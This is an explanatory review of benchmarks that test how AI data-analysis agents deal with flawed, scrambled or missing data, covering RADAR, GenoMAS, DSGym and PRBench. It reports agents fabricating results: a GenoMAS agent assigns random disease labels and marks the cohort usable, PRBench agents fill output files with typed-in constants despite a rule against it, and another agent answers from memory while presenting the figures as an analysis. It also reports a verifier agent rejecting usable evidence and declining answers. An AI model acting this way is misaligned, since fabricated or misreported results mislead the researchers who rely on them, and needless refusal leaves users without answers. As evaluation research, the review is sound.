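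BioAgent Bench's decoy result has the same weakness as this example, since it records only whether the agent used the planted file. An agent that compared three of the four *Micrococcus* genomes and ignored *E. coli* would count as avoiding the decoy. The Data Agent Benchmark has the opposite weakness, because its automatic checks accept any response that contains the complete correct answer, even if it also contains wrong items. If a question asks which books have a perfect rating, an agent could pass by listing every book in the catalogue. Ma and colleagues accept this because detecting the extra items would require human reviewers or a language model as judge.

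Agents discard too much in practice. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave agents the data, code and text of eight published studies of mouse brains. They asked the agents to convert the data into a common format that a simple model could use to predict what each mouse saw or did from its neural activity. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each converted every data set three times, and the researchers compared the results with conversions they had written themselves.

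One data set contained about 4.1 million neurons, and the right choice was to keep them all so that later users could select what they needed. Claude Code did so in all three runs. Codex kept 7.4%, 8.7% and 2.5% of them, using a different rule each time, and its third run left out the primary visual cortex entirely. The original study had selected neurons for particular analyses, and Codex treated such selections as part of preparing the data. This is partly excusable, because the instructions required agents to match the processing described in the paper, including the filtering of low-quality neurons.

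The usual check on the final output would have missed the worst of these runs. With 2.5% of the neurons, the model predicted what the mouse was seeing 1.2 times as accurately as it did with the researchers' version, and the mouse's position about twice as accurately. Codex had kept neurons that responded differently to different images, and such neurons are useful for predicting which image the mouse saw. The filter can't explain the whole improvement, though, because a later run with a newer model kept every neuron and also more than doubled the accuracy for position.

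Always keeping everything would not have worked either. In another data set, Claude Code kept about seven to eight times as many neurons as the researchers did, probably because it did not remove poorly recorded ones, while Codex matched their number almost exactly. Each agent was right on one data set and wrong on the other, so the choice of data set can make an agent look careful or careless about relevance.

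The problem persisted in tests of newer models with a revised prompt. On the data set with 4.1 million neurons, GPT-5.6 no longer discarded neurons, but Claude Opus 5 kept only about 4% of them in two of three runs. In a third data set, one of the six original runs kept just 12 of 44 recording sessions, as did four of the six runs with newer models.

Judging whether an omission was justified takes considerable expertise. Two scientists each rated 1,236 of the original agents' decisions about filtering and other processing choices, and agreed on 90% of them when they only had to separate acceptable from unacceptable. Language models acting as judges without the reference conversions caught 28% and 56% of the mistakes that the first scientist identified. With the references, they caught 72% and 86%, but around two thirds of their objections were to decisions that the scientist considered acceptable.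 Zhang and Branson suggest that people who publish data should state the expected totals, such as the number of sessions and neurons, so that an agent can check its own totals against them and detect missing or extra sessions.

An early omission can also make all the later results that depend on it wrong. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of dependence for errors in general by asking agents to build chains of database tables in which later tables draw on earlier ones. GPT-5 scored 62% when each table was tested separately with correct inputs, but 31% when a table earned no credit if anything it depended on was wrong.

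Caution can also make an agent reject the evidence it needs. Sourati and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Working alone, the model answered correctly in four calls. When it worked in a team of agents where a verifier had to approve each result, the verifier refused to accept a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as a measure of fraud, and after 41 calls the team reported that the answer could not be determined. On one of the five benchmarks, the team with GPT-6 Astra declined to answer 15.5% of the questions after its verifier had rejected usable evidence. All of those runs would pass a decoy test.

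## Second view: the agent should repair the data and still answer correctly

Suppose a shop's sales table has 50,000 rows, and twelve are missing a price. An agent that refused to add up the sales would be little help, because nearly every real table has a few flaws like this. A competent analyst would work out the missing prices from other columns if possible, leave out rows whose price can't be recovered, and report the total. On this view, the agent should do the same, and it fails if it stops when the sound data could still answer the question.

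Requiring the agent to repair the data and answer also makes grading easier, because the tester can work out the right answer beforehand and compare it with the agent's. In BioAgent Bench, people had to read the transcripts to judge whether an agent had noticed a corrupted file. Gu and colleagues chose to compare answers in the RADAR benchmark partly because a language model used as a judge can be inconsistent and biased.

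### How RADAR decides what the right answer is

Each RADAR question goes through the same steps:

1. Experts choose a sound table *T* and a question *Q* that has one definite answer.
2. They write an answer function *f*, a short program that computes the answer from any table with the necessary columns.
3. They write a perturbation function *g*, which takes *T* and *Q* and returns two tables. The perturbed table *T*ₚ contains the fault. The recovered table *T*ᵣ is what should remain after correct cleaning, with rows removed or values corrected.
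4. The fault must matter, so *f*(*Q*, *T*ₚ) has to be wrong or impossible to compute.
5. The agent receives *Q* and *T*ₚ, and passes if its answer equals *f*(*Q*, *T*ᵣ).

The standard is therefore the answer from the recovered table, which can differ from the answer in the original. The taxi table shows how. Dividing total fares by total distance gave $3.52 per mile, but "average fare per mile" can also mean the average of each ride's own rate:

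| | Ride 1 (5.3 miles) | Ride 2 (8.2 miles) | Ride 3 (7.0 miles) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | $3.49 | $3.05 | $4.11 | $3.55 |
| Third fare reads −1, fault missed | $3.49 | $3.05 | −$0.14 | $2.13 |
| Third ride dropped | $3.49 | $3.05 | none | $3.27 |

The expected answer is $3.27, which is 8% below the true average of $3.55, because the agent cannot recover the third fare from the damaged table. When other columns determine the lost value, the agent has to restore it. For example, if a patient's body-mass index is missing but height and weight are present, dropping the patient would give the wrong answer.

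An agent that removed the third ride but divided the totals would answer $3.22. It would fail even though it handled the fault properly, because RADAR accepts a decimal answer only within one unit of its last digit. The questions must therefore be unambiguous, and many include detailed rounding instructions.

The printed example also contains a drop-off time of 99:99 in the second ride. A good repair depends on the question as well as the table, and drop-off time doesn't affect fare per mile, so the ride should stay. An agent that discarded every row with anything odd in it would keep only the first ride and answer $3.49.

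RADAR uses five types of fault: missing values, bad values such as −1 or "TEST", implausible extremes, inconsistent formats such as "22" and "22 lbs", and contradictions between cells. Each damaged table contains only one type. Twelve data scientists supplied 27 source tables on subjects such as health, education and business. Experts wrote 260 perturbation functions for the 53 tasks based on these tables. Because the functions work on tables of any size, Gu and colleagues could generate 2,980 test instances.

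Contributors were asked for tasks that leading models would get wrong once the data were damaged. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would fail on an ordinary company's files, but readers can still use them to compare agents and types of fault.

### What the models of 2025 could repair

Gu and colleagues tested nine models in two ways. Without code, a model read the table as text and reasoned its way to an answer. With code, it could also run Python, for up to five steps. The main comparison used 313 tables with ten columns each. These are the percentages of correct answers for two OpenAI models, o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, and GPT-4.1, which does not:

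| Table | o4-mini, no code | o4-mini, code | GPT-4.1, no code | GPT-4.1, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.0 | 100 | 17.0 | 98.1 |
| Missing values | 49.1 | 50.9 | 13.2 | 37.7 |
| Bad values | 58.5 | 54.7 | 11.3 | 41.5 |
| Extreme values | 56.2 | 83.3 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Inconsistent formats | 73.6 | 79.2 | 28.3 | 73.6 |
| Contradictions | 32.1 | 41.1 | 12.5 | 30.4 |

Code nearly eliminated errors on the clean tables, where GPT-4.1 had mostly failed at the arithmetic, but it helped much less on the damaged ones. With code, o4-mini handled extreme values far better, but its score on missing values barely moved and its score on bad values fell slightly. The 59% fall mentioned earlier is for contradictions alone. Across all five fault types its average was about 62%. No model reached 50% on contradictions, with or without code.

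To find a contradiction, the agent has to compare cells, for example by checking a runner's rank and finishing time against other runners' results. Standard cleaning code rarely does this. It checks each column separately for blanks, negative numbers and extreme values.

The type of repair also mattered. In 105 of the damaged tables the agent had to drop rows, and in 102 it had to derive or replace values (this comparison excludes format faults). Without code, o4-mini scored 49.0% on dropping rows and 47.6% on deriving or replacing values. With code, it rose to 67.6% on the first task but slipped to 44.8% on the second. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, had a wider gap, scoring 66.7% and 31.4%. Dropping rows takes one line of standard code, whereas deriving a value requires the agent to work out how the columns relate.

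One of GPT-4.1's failures shows that a derived value can look sensible and still be wrong. GPT-4.1 was asked for the average age of Olympic gold medallists, but three winners' ages were recorded as −1. It found all three and replaced each −1 with the athlete's average age when winning their other gold medals. But other rows in the table gave those athletes' exact ages at the same Games. A user would probably have accepted the resulting average of 24.47. Exact matching is useful here because a judge who read only the explanation might have accepted it too.

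### Newer models, and the difference between finding and fixing

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, ran five newer models on the same 313 tables in August and September 2026. With code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 59.7% correctly, GPT-5 Mini 56.9%, Qwen Plus 54.0%, GLM-4.5-Air 41.2% and MiniMax-M2.5 32.6%. These figures include the clean tables, as does o4-mini's 2025 score of about 68%.

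This doesn't mean that agents have become worse at repair, because most of the five are small or inexpensive models, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran with extended reasoning off, while o4-mini used its highest setting. The scores don't indicate how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform, but they do show that RADAR is still difficult for models that many companies would choose on price. *SleuthBench* (2026) uses related faults, such as missing values recorded as ordinary-looking codes, but its results on newer models are mainly relevant to whether agents should look for faults unprompted.

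Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out where the repairs go wrong. For 154 of the damaged tables, paid reviewers recorded which faulty cells were relevant to the question and how to deal with each. Three models then answered the questions from three versions of each table: the damaged table as it stood, the same table with every relevant faulty cell marked as an error, and the table with the reviewers' repairs already made.

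| Agent with code | Damaged | Faults marked | Already repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |

The agents did the calculations almost perfectly once the table was sound. Telling them exactly where the faults were improved their results by only 8 to 11 percentage points, and those gains might be due to chance. Most of the difficulty lay in deciding what to do about a known fault.

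The markers may cause some of the gap. A cell with a format fault, such as "22 lbs", still contains the right number, but wrapping it in more text makes it harder for code to read, and an agent that turned unreadable cells into blanks would lose the value. This could not easily explain a gap of 39 to 59 points, because the agents knew what the markers meant and only some of the tables had format faults.

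Another comparison also shows that detecting faulty rows and answering correctly are connected, but that a tester can't infer one from the other. Qwen Plus inspected each table five times, with the rows in a different order each time, and listed the suspect rows. In 111 tables the list included every relevant faulty row, but the agent, with detailed written guidance on repair, answered 39 of those questions wrongly. In another 30 tables the list missed at least one, and the agent answered 16 correctly anyway, perhaps because it could still examine the whole table while calculating.

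The written guidance explained, for instance, how to read inconsistent number formats and when a missing value could be calculated from other columns. With the same lists of suspect rows, Qwen Plus's accuracy across all 313 tables was 64.9% with this guidance, compared with 58.5% with a short set of general rules. The guidance corrected 47 answers but made 27 correct ones wrong. Combining it with the five inspections improved all five models by 4 to 19 points over the ordinary code agent, though the best reached only 67.7%.

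### What an exact match rewards

A RADAR score measures how well a model repairs data when told what kinds of fault to look for. The instructions named all five types, gave examples of each, and told the model to recover the data if reasonable and otherwise "discard the row." An agent that normally accepts its input without checking it might do well with these instructions and badly without them.

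The instructions also reward blind cleaning. If a price is missing and nobody can recover it, the expected repair is to drop the row, so an agent that always deletes rows with blanks would pass without considering whether the price could be recovered. Gu and colleagues saw this in the transcripts, where models with code often applied generic routines without identifying the particular problem. Such agents fail the questions that require a derived value, which is a good reason to report the two kinds of question separately.

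Some agents also make mistakes on clean tables. In one RADAR task, the agent had to calculate the average speed of a moving object from its recorded positions. The table had no faults, but Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the fastest and slowest readings with a standard statistical rule and reported an incorrect average of 3.694. Using code, Gemini answered 84.9% of the clean questions correctly.

However, an agent can repair the data correctly and still submit a wrong answer. In a question about the number of nurses per state, o4-mini's code returned the correct figure of 52,786, but the model then redid the sum in its reasoning and submitted 51,738. Exact-match scoring counts this as a data-handling failure, although the code handled the missing data correctly.

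Some of the questions may not require any repair. The reviewers working with Zhang and colleagues found no fault that could affect the answer in 13 of the 154 damaged tables, so the repaired versions of those 13 should have been the same as the damaged ones. Qwen Plus got only three of the 154 repaired tables wrong, so it must have answered at least ten of the 13 correctly from an essentially unchanged table. This conflicts with RADAR's rule that every fault must make the obvious calculation give a wrong answer. If the other damaged tables are similar, around 8% of them test only ordinary arithmetic.

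When an agent works without code, its score also depends partly on where the perturbation function puts the faults, though their position should be irrelevant to the answer. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found all the relevant faulty rows in 43.9% of tables when those rows were near the top, and in 60.6% when they were near the bottom. With code, the difference was only about three points and could be chance.

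The most important restriction is that every fault must have one agreed repair, so that there is a single answer to match. Analysts often face problems with no agreed repair. For example, they might exclude an extreme but possible income, cap it, or report the result both ways, and each choice could be defensible. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves such cases out. Their method could accept several recovered tables for one question, but the current version doesn't do so.

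This restriction also means that no RADAR question rewards a refusal. At least 90% of the rows are always intact, so an answer always exists, and the instructions for the version without code require the model to "conclude with your most reasonable answer." RADAR never tests an agent on data that can't support an answer, so an agent that would invent a figure in that case could still get a high score. The damaged-file test in BioAgent Bench complements RADAR, because an agent that stops at every fault would do well on that test but score zero on RADAR's damaged tables, and an agent that never stops could get the opposite results.

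The score also doesn't depend on what the agent tells the user. The required output is a bare value with no formatting, so an agent that drops the bad fare without mentioning it still gets full marks.

### Repairing data for another model to learn from

Testers do not need to agree on one correct repair if they judge the cleaned data by how well a machine-learning model trained on it performs. They damage a data set, ask an agent to clean it, train a fixed model on the result, and test that model on sound data. If the cleaning worked, the model should perform nearly as well as one trained on the undamaged data.

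Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025), in *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, tried this with three data sets from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The data sets covered Titanic passengers, meat consumption by country, and 100,000 hotel bookings. They planted three systematic errors in each. The agents could edit values and delete rows or columns, but couldn't change how a model was trained on the data. After each submission, the agents received the trained model's score on sound data and could try again.

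None of the four models tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) recovered the full loss on any data set. On the hotel data, each improved the score by less than 1%. They usually found errors visible within one row, such as an impossible value, but missed those that appeared only across many rows. For example, none noticed that the researchers had added ten days to the time between booking and arrival for every booking in 2016.

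It may have been unreasonable to expect anyone to find that error. Ten extra days could be a real change in how people booked in 2016, and the table alone may not be enough to distinguish this from a recording error. Two data scientists given an hour per data set also achieved no improvement on the hotel data, though they achieved improvements of 6.2% on the Titanic data and 2.5% on the meat consumption data.

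Even when an agent found an error, its repair was often arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that landlocked countries such as Nepal had implausibly high fish consumption, then multiplied the values by 0.3 with no basis in the data. In the hotel data, the researchers blanked out 70% of the entries for guests from Portugal in 2016 and 2017. Agents typically filled the gaps with "Other", although the intact bookings from 2015 showed that Portugal was by far the most likely answer.

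The agents also relied heavily on trial and error. o3-mini used about 85% of its code calls to prepare another submission instead of examining the data. Longer runs helped in some cases. With ten times as much text to work with, Gemini 2.0 Flash raised its improvement on the Titanic data from 3.7% to 8.9%, more than the data scientists had achieved in their hour.

These models are now old, and a more recent test gives better results. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-3, to clean about 40,000 examples for training a small language model to use software tools. Each example contains a user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the correct tool call. The testers damaged 42% of the examples in seven ways, such as deleting arguments from calls or replacing the user's request with a different one. The agents didn't know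 which examples were damaged, and had 24 hours to assemble a training set of at most 16,000 examples. They could not edit the examples one by one, so they had to write code or use a smaller model to process them in bulk.

| Training set | Main test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the damaged data | 70.5% | 55.2% |
| Cleaned by agents (range of averages for the seven models) | 80.8–82.0% | 57.3–59.4% |
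| Prepared from the data before damage | 81.7% | 60.2% |

On the main test, the agents recovered between 93% and slightly more than 100% of the loss. They recovered only about 40% to 85% on the hidden test, which used a different collection of tool-use questions and gave them no feedback. Part of their success on the main test therefore came from fitting the training data to that test, so the hidden test is a better measure of how well they cleaned the data.

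The score also doesn't measure how much data the agents repaired. They needed only 16,000 examples and more than 23,000 were undamaged, so an agent that identified and discarded every damaged example would not have had to repair any. Some agents did make careful corrections. GLM-5.2, for example, converted numbers stored as text back into numbers but left identifiers alone where the conversion would have been wrong. Because the score is a trained model's accuracy, such corrections count only if they improve the model's next test result.

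Feedback also played a large part. Across all 21 runs, the agents' first training sets averaged 73.2%, less than three points above the random sample. Some of those first attempts may have been deliberate baselines for measuring the effect of later changes. GPT-5.6 Sol needed the feedback least, averaging 79.8% on its first attempt. Most people who give an agent a damaged table have no sound test set to check the repair against, so an agent's first attempt is closer to what they would receive.

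## Third view: the agent should find nothing where the data show nothing

An agent can repair a table only if the table still holds enough information to answer the question, and some inputs don't. The columns may no longer be related to each other, or the column the question depends on may be missing. On this view, the agent should report that the data show no effect or are insufficient to answer the question, and it fails if it delivers a finding anyway.

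The tester knows the right response to such inputs in advance. Suppose a tester scrambles school records so that each school's class size is paired with another school's test scores. An agent that reports a benefit from smaller classes is then wrong about the file, even if smaller classes do raise scores in real schools.

The right response depends on what is wrong with the data. If the records are scrambled, an agent can test for a relationship and truthfully report that it found none. If the class sizes are missing, the agent should say that it cannot tell whether there is an effect, because it has no more basis for reporting "no effect" than "a large effect".

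A single wrong "yes" on scrambled data is weak evidence of a faulty agent. Analysts commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. By that standard, a careful analyst who runs one test on each of twenty scrambled files will, on average, find an effect in one. Testers therefore have to run the agent many times and look at the spread of its answers.

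### A hundred runs on real data and a hundred on noise

Rewolinski and colleagues did this with 11 public data sets, each paired with a yes-or-no question from published research. The agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex. It received the data, a description of the columns and the question, and had to return a whole number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes) with an explanation. The agent analysed each real data set 100 times and a version with independently shuffled columns another 100 times.

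The runs were not exact repeats. In each one, the testers also made one of five changes that should not affect a competent analyst's answer, and they used each change 20 times:

- They added columns of irrelevant data.
- They replaced the column names with labels such as "feature1".
- They swapped the column names around but left the values and the written descriptions alone.
- They put a statement before the question expressing a strong belief that the answer was yes.
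- They did the same with a strong belief that the answer was no.

Swapping the names is less neutral than the other changes, because a column called "age" that contains incomes is itself a fault, and a good analyst might ask about it before continuing. In a separate analysis with a different harness, swapped names tended to change the agents' conclusions the most. In the main experiment, though, the type of change explained only about 2.5% of the variation in the answers, so the choice of change can't have affected the results much.

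The testers then applied two checks. The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. They drew 100 answers at random from the 100 they had, allowing repeats, and took the average. They did this 10,000 times, and the data set passed if fewer than 5% of the averages were 50 or lower.

The Overlap check compares the answers on real data with the answers on shuffled data. The testers smoothed each set of answers into a curve with an area of 1, *f*_alt for the real data and *f*_null for the shuffled data. The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both curves:

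OVL = ∫ min(*f*_alt(*x*), *f*_null(*x*)) d*x*

Here *x* runs from 0 to 100. Two curves that never overlap give 0, and identical curves give 1. A data set passed if its coefficient was below 0.2. The calculation is easier to follow with three bins instead of a curve:

| Share of answers | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shuffled data | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

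The bottom row adds up to 0.4, so this agent would fail under the demanding threshold of 0.2, even though it gave high answers six times as often on the real data.

Neither check is enough alone. An agent that answered 70 to everything would pass the Yes check but fail the Overlap check with an overlap of 1, while one that answered around 10 on noise and around 30 on real data would pass the Overlap check without ever answering yes.

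The testers also built artificial outcomes to see whether the checks respond to evidence. The other columns explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation in these outcomes. At 0%, all 11 data sets failed both checks, which was the correct result. With more signal, the answers generally rose and the overlap fell. The answers fell in two data sets, where the relationship ran opposite to the direction the question asked about.

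### Five yeses, five noes and one unstable answer

| Question | Average, shuffled | Average, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better student ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth during life than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do footballers with darker skin get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
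| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which capuchin monkeys win a contest? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
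| Does a modified web page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of the majority vary by culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

The five data sets at the bottom failed both checks, but these failures are not errors by the agent. Its average answer on the real data was "no", with scores between 20.5 and 34.5. An agent that finds no effect in real data will answer much as it does on noise, so it will fail the Yes check and will probably fail the Overlap check. Rewolinski and colleagues call these the least ambiguous cases. They warn people who run an agent only once, because each of the 11 data sets produced a "yes" in at least one run.

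The checks can catch an agent claiming an effect that the data don't support, but not one missing a real effect, because nobody knows the true answer for the real data. An agent too cautious to report a real difference between the capuchin groups would get the same result as one that correctly found none.

The school data set, caschools, is the only one with a "yes" that failed the comparison with noise. The researchers read this as a sign that the conclusion may not be grounded in the data. The averages suggest instead that the agent was responding to something in the school data, but inconsistently. Its average score was 38.5 points higher on the real school data than on the shuffled version, a wider gap than the 23.6 points for mortgages, which passed. The school data evidently failed because the agent's answers varied so much from run to run that many fell in the range it also used for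 noise.

Human analysts also reach different conclusions. When three data scientists scored 29 reports by human teams on the red-card question, they rated 76% as "yes", compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human teams' scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40.

Few users would pay for 200 runs. For eight of the 11 data sets, five to ten runs were enough to give the final verdict more than 95% of the time. For the school data, it took about 50 runs per sample for half of the samples to match the final verdict, and the mortgage data needed about 100 runs to give a stable verdict. With only two or three runs, a data set can pass the Yes check just because all the answers happen to be above 50.

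The result also depends on what counts as "nothing". In another experiment, the comparison data contained a very weak relationship that explained 1% of the variation. The agent's average answer on these data rose above 50 for the red card and mortgage questions, and neither question then passed both checks. In a large data set, even a tiny relationship can be statistically significant. An agent that answers "yes" may therefore be right about the statistics but still mislead a school or bank that needs an effect large enough to act on.

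### How an agent finds effects in noise

On shuffled data, the agent's average answer was below 32 for every question, so it usually gave the right response. It was almost certain about human tooth loss with the real data (93.9) but leaned towards "no" with the shuffled data (26.5). This shows that it was not simply repeating published findings, although it may have seen these well-known data sets in training.

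Rewolinski and colleagues read the exceptions and found two main causes. The first was that the agent sometimes misread its own statistics. In one shuffled version of the survey on affairs, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children reported an affair. The agent's two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87. A p-value of 0.78 means chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 78% of the time, so the result is no evidence of an effect. The agent treated it as support and answered 80.

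In other runs the agent tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one. With the shuffled data on children's copying, it found no effect of age, and no effect of culture on whether children copied anyone. But several of the eight sites seemed to differ in how often children followed the majority (the smallest p-value was about 0.006), and the agent answered 70. With the shuffled chimpanzee data, sex appeared to matter (p = 0.012), but age and help did not. A second model showed no effects, and the agent answered 60.

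Some of this is chance. If an analyst runs three independent tests on noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The chimpanzee question also covers three influences at once without specifying whether one is enough for a "yes". The agent described its result as a weak yes based on sex alone, which fairly reflects the tests. A better analyst would have added that one positive among several tests is weak evidence.

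Users can't solve the problem by asking an agent how sure it is. A second agent read each finished analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeat analyses would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between these estimates and the actual frequencies was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data (1 would mean identical rankings).

The experiment does not test whether the agent recognises that the data are scrambled. The instructions required only a score and an explanation, with an answer of "no" when evidence was lacking, so an agent could do well by running one standard test and accepting the result. Independent shuffling often left clues in the data. The survey on affairs, for example, could list a 22-year-old who has been married for 15 years, and a person who looked at a few such rows would suspect the file before testing any hypothesis.

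People can also scramble files by accident. Sorting one column of a spreadsheet without the others breaks the same connections. An agent that then answers "no effect" passes this test, but its user may conclude that a medicine or a training course doesn't work when the fault is in the file. Shuffling only the outcome column would be a subtler test, since the other columns would still fit together. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest moving toward subtler tests in future work, along with trying more agents.

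### Questions answered without the file

In the second design, the agent gets questions without the data files. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models this way in *DSGym*, using questions from three established benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. These appear to be relative falls, which would mean that the models kept more than half of their usual score on the latter two. DAEval questions often require exact figures, such as the number of rows left after cleaning, which are hard to guess.

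An agent can answer some questions correctly without the data. One in QRData asks whether the variable "smoke" is numerical or categorical, and a model can answer "categorical" from the name. Others come from textbooks that a model may remember. In one run, the question was whether more patients became free of pain after acupuncture or in the control group. The agent searched its folder and found no data. It then typed in figures from memory, 10 of 43 patients against 2 of 46, calculated 23.26% and 4.35%, and gave the correct answer.

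Under this view, that run was a failure. The agent had detected that it had no file, but it ran a calculation that made a remembered result look like an analysis. If a hospital had asked the same question about its own trial and the file had failed to upload, the hospital would have received the textbook's result.

Models can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly by luck. Nie and colleagues marked a question as solvable without data if at least three of the five models answered it correctly. On a question with three options, five models guessing independently would meet that threshold about 21% of the time. The filter therefore probably removes some questions that do need the data, but this is a minor loss for a benchmark meant to measure data analysis. Applying the filter to QRData lowered the accuracy of models that did have the files by up to about 21%.

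The audit measures how far the questions depend on the data. It counted correct answers, so it doesn't show how often a model objected that the file was missing. The audit matters most for people who test agents with bad files. If an agent can answer from memory, it can ignore a damaged file and still be right, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it repaired the data. Testers can easily check for this by running the same question with no file.

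Liu, Li and Wang (2025), in *GenoMAS*, ran such a control on their own task, identifying the genes associated with a disease or other trait. OpenAI's o3 scored an F1 of 5.1% from memory, while their full system scored 60.5% with the data, so memory is clearly not enough for that task. On DiscoveryBench, however, they found the problem that Nie and colleagues describe. Nine of its 20 public biology tasks contained the answer in the question, and a model that did no analysis scored about 70 out of 100 on them.

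### Missing labels and random ones

GenoMAS is a team of six language-model agents that works with public data on gene activity, grouped into cohorts that each contain the samples from one study. Before any analysis, an agent must turn loosely written notes about the samples into labels, such as 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for a healthy person. Some cohorts lack this information, and the agent can then mark the trait as unavailable. Liu and colleagues used the GenoTEX benchmark, which scores whether a system correctly accepts or rejects a cohort and so includes cases where the right answer is to reject it.

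The agents often correctly declined to analyze unsuitable data. One cohort, retrieved for a study of stroke, contained tissue from blocked neck arteries but no record of which patients had suffered a stroke. The agent began preparing the data, noticed the gap, marked the trait as unavailable and stopped. In another case, it rejected a cohort of people with lung disease because none of them had the bleeding disorder under study.

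In other cohorts the agent made labels from whatever data it received. When it needed labels for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, it received a study of coeliac disease and used a measurement of the patients' intestinal lining instead. For a question about human longevity it received data from mice, and it labelled every mouse older than a year as long-lived, although the data only recorded each mouse's age when the researchers took the sample. For high blood pressure it received a cohort in which every patient had the condition, and it labelled as healthy those whose medication was working.

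The most extreme case concerned atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries. In one cohort, the software had reduced the notes on all the samples to a single technical remark, so the agent couldn't tell who was ill. It wrote code that picked 40% of the samples at random and labelled them as patients. It also gave each sample a random sex and a random age between 40 and 80. The labels passed an automatic check of their distribution, and the system saved the cohort as usable.

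Without being asked, the agent had in effect scrambled the data by attaching real gene measurements to invented patients. Any link a later analysis found between a gene and the disease would be meaningless.

Liu and colleagues found this behaviour in two cohorts, both for atherosclerosis. It seems to be rare, since GenoTEX contains 913 data sets, but they found it by reading records afterwards, not by running a test designed to provoke it. Nobody knows how often the agent would invent labels if a tester deliberately made the notes unreadable in a hundred cohorts. The system's programming agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025.

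The agent disclosed in its notes on both cohorts that it had generated synthetic data "for testing purposes only". A person who read the notes would have caught the problem, but the next program in the chain needed only the cohort's status, which was "usable". Liu and colleagues propose a fixed rule that forbids synthetic labels and marks every unreadable cohort "unavailable". They also want the system to check that a cohort concerns the disease in question before it looks for labels.

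Sometimes an agent should continue even though a label is missing. One biology task by Nie and colleagues concerned blood cells, but no cells in the file were labelled "blood". The agent used cells from lymph nodes without saying so. The experts who wrote the stored answer had also used a substitute, cells from the spleen, which they regard as the common choice. An agent that declined to answer would have scored zero. Banning random values would lose nothing, but a strict rule against substitutes would block some accepted scientific practice.

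FlowBench and Zhang and Li's experiment with deleted evidence both deliberately tested whether agents would decline, and their results conflicted. An explicit option to decline evidently helps, since Zhang and Li's agents did better once they had one, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. GenoMAS agents always had such an option and still invented labels in two cohorts.

### Invented results after a failed calculation

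Agents also make up results when the inputs are sound but the calculation fails. The agent should then report that it has no result. In another DSGym biology task, GPT-5.1 had to score 2,000 genes and name the highest-scoring one. Its code timed out before it finished scoring them, and the agent answered with the first gene in the list. Nie and colleagues discovered the reason only when they read the record of the failed run.

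*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour on a larger scale. The benchmark contains 30 published physics papers. An agent receives a paper, writes the simulation from scratch and produces data files that should match the published results. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall, and no agent fully reproduced any paper.

In several tasks, the agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, ran too slowly or didn't converge. It then filled the output files with fixed values, simple approximations or hand-fitted curves without looking for the cause. In one materials physics task, the program had all the expected parts, but the scripts that produced the figures never used the simulation. They drew smooth decay curves from constants the agent had typed in, and some of the numbers were wrong by orders of magnitude.

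The instructions had explicitly forbidden typed-in results. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually stop attending to such rules during long runs but continue to attend to the required file format. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by repeating the rule halfway through. They identified the behaviour while analysing failures, so, as with the GenoMAS cases, there is no controlled comparison.

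The scoring only partly discouraged agents from inventing data. Numerical accuracy counted for 60% of the score, so invented data usually earned little. But another 5% depended on whether the agent had produced all the required files with non-trivial content. An agent that admitted its simulation had failed and left the files out would lose those points, and the scoring formula did not reward the admission.

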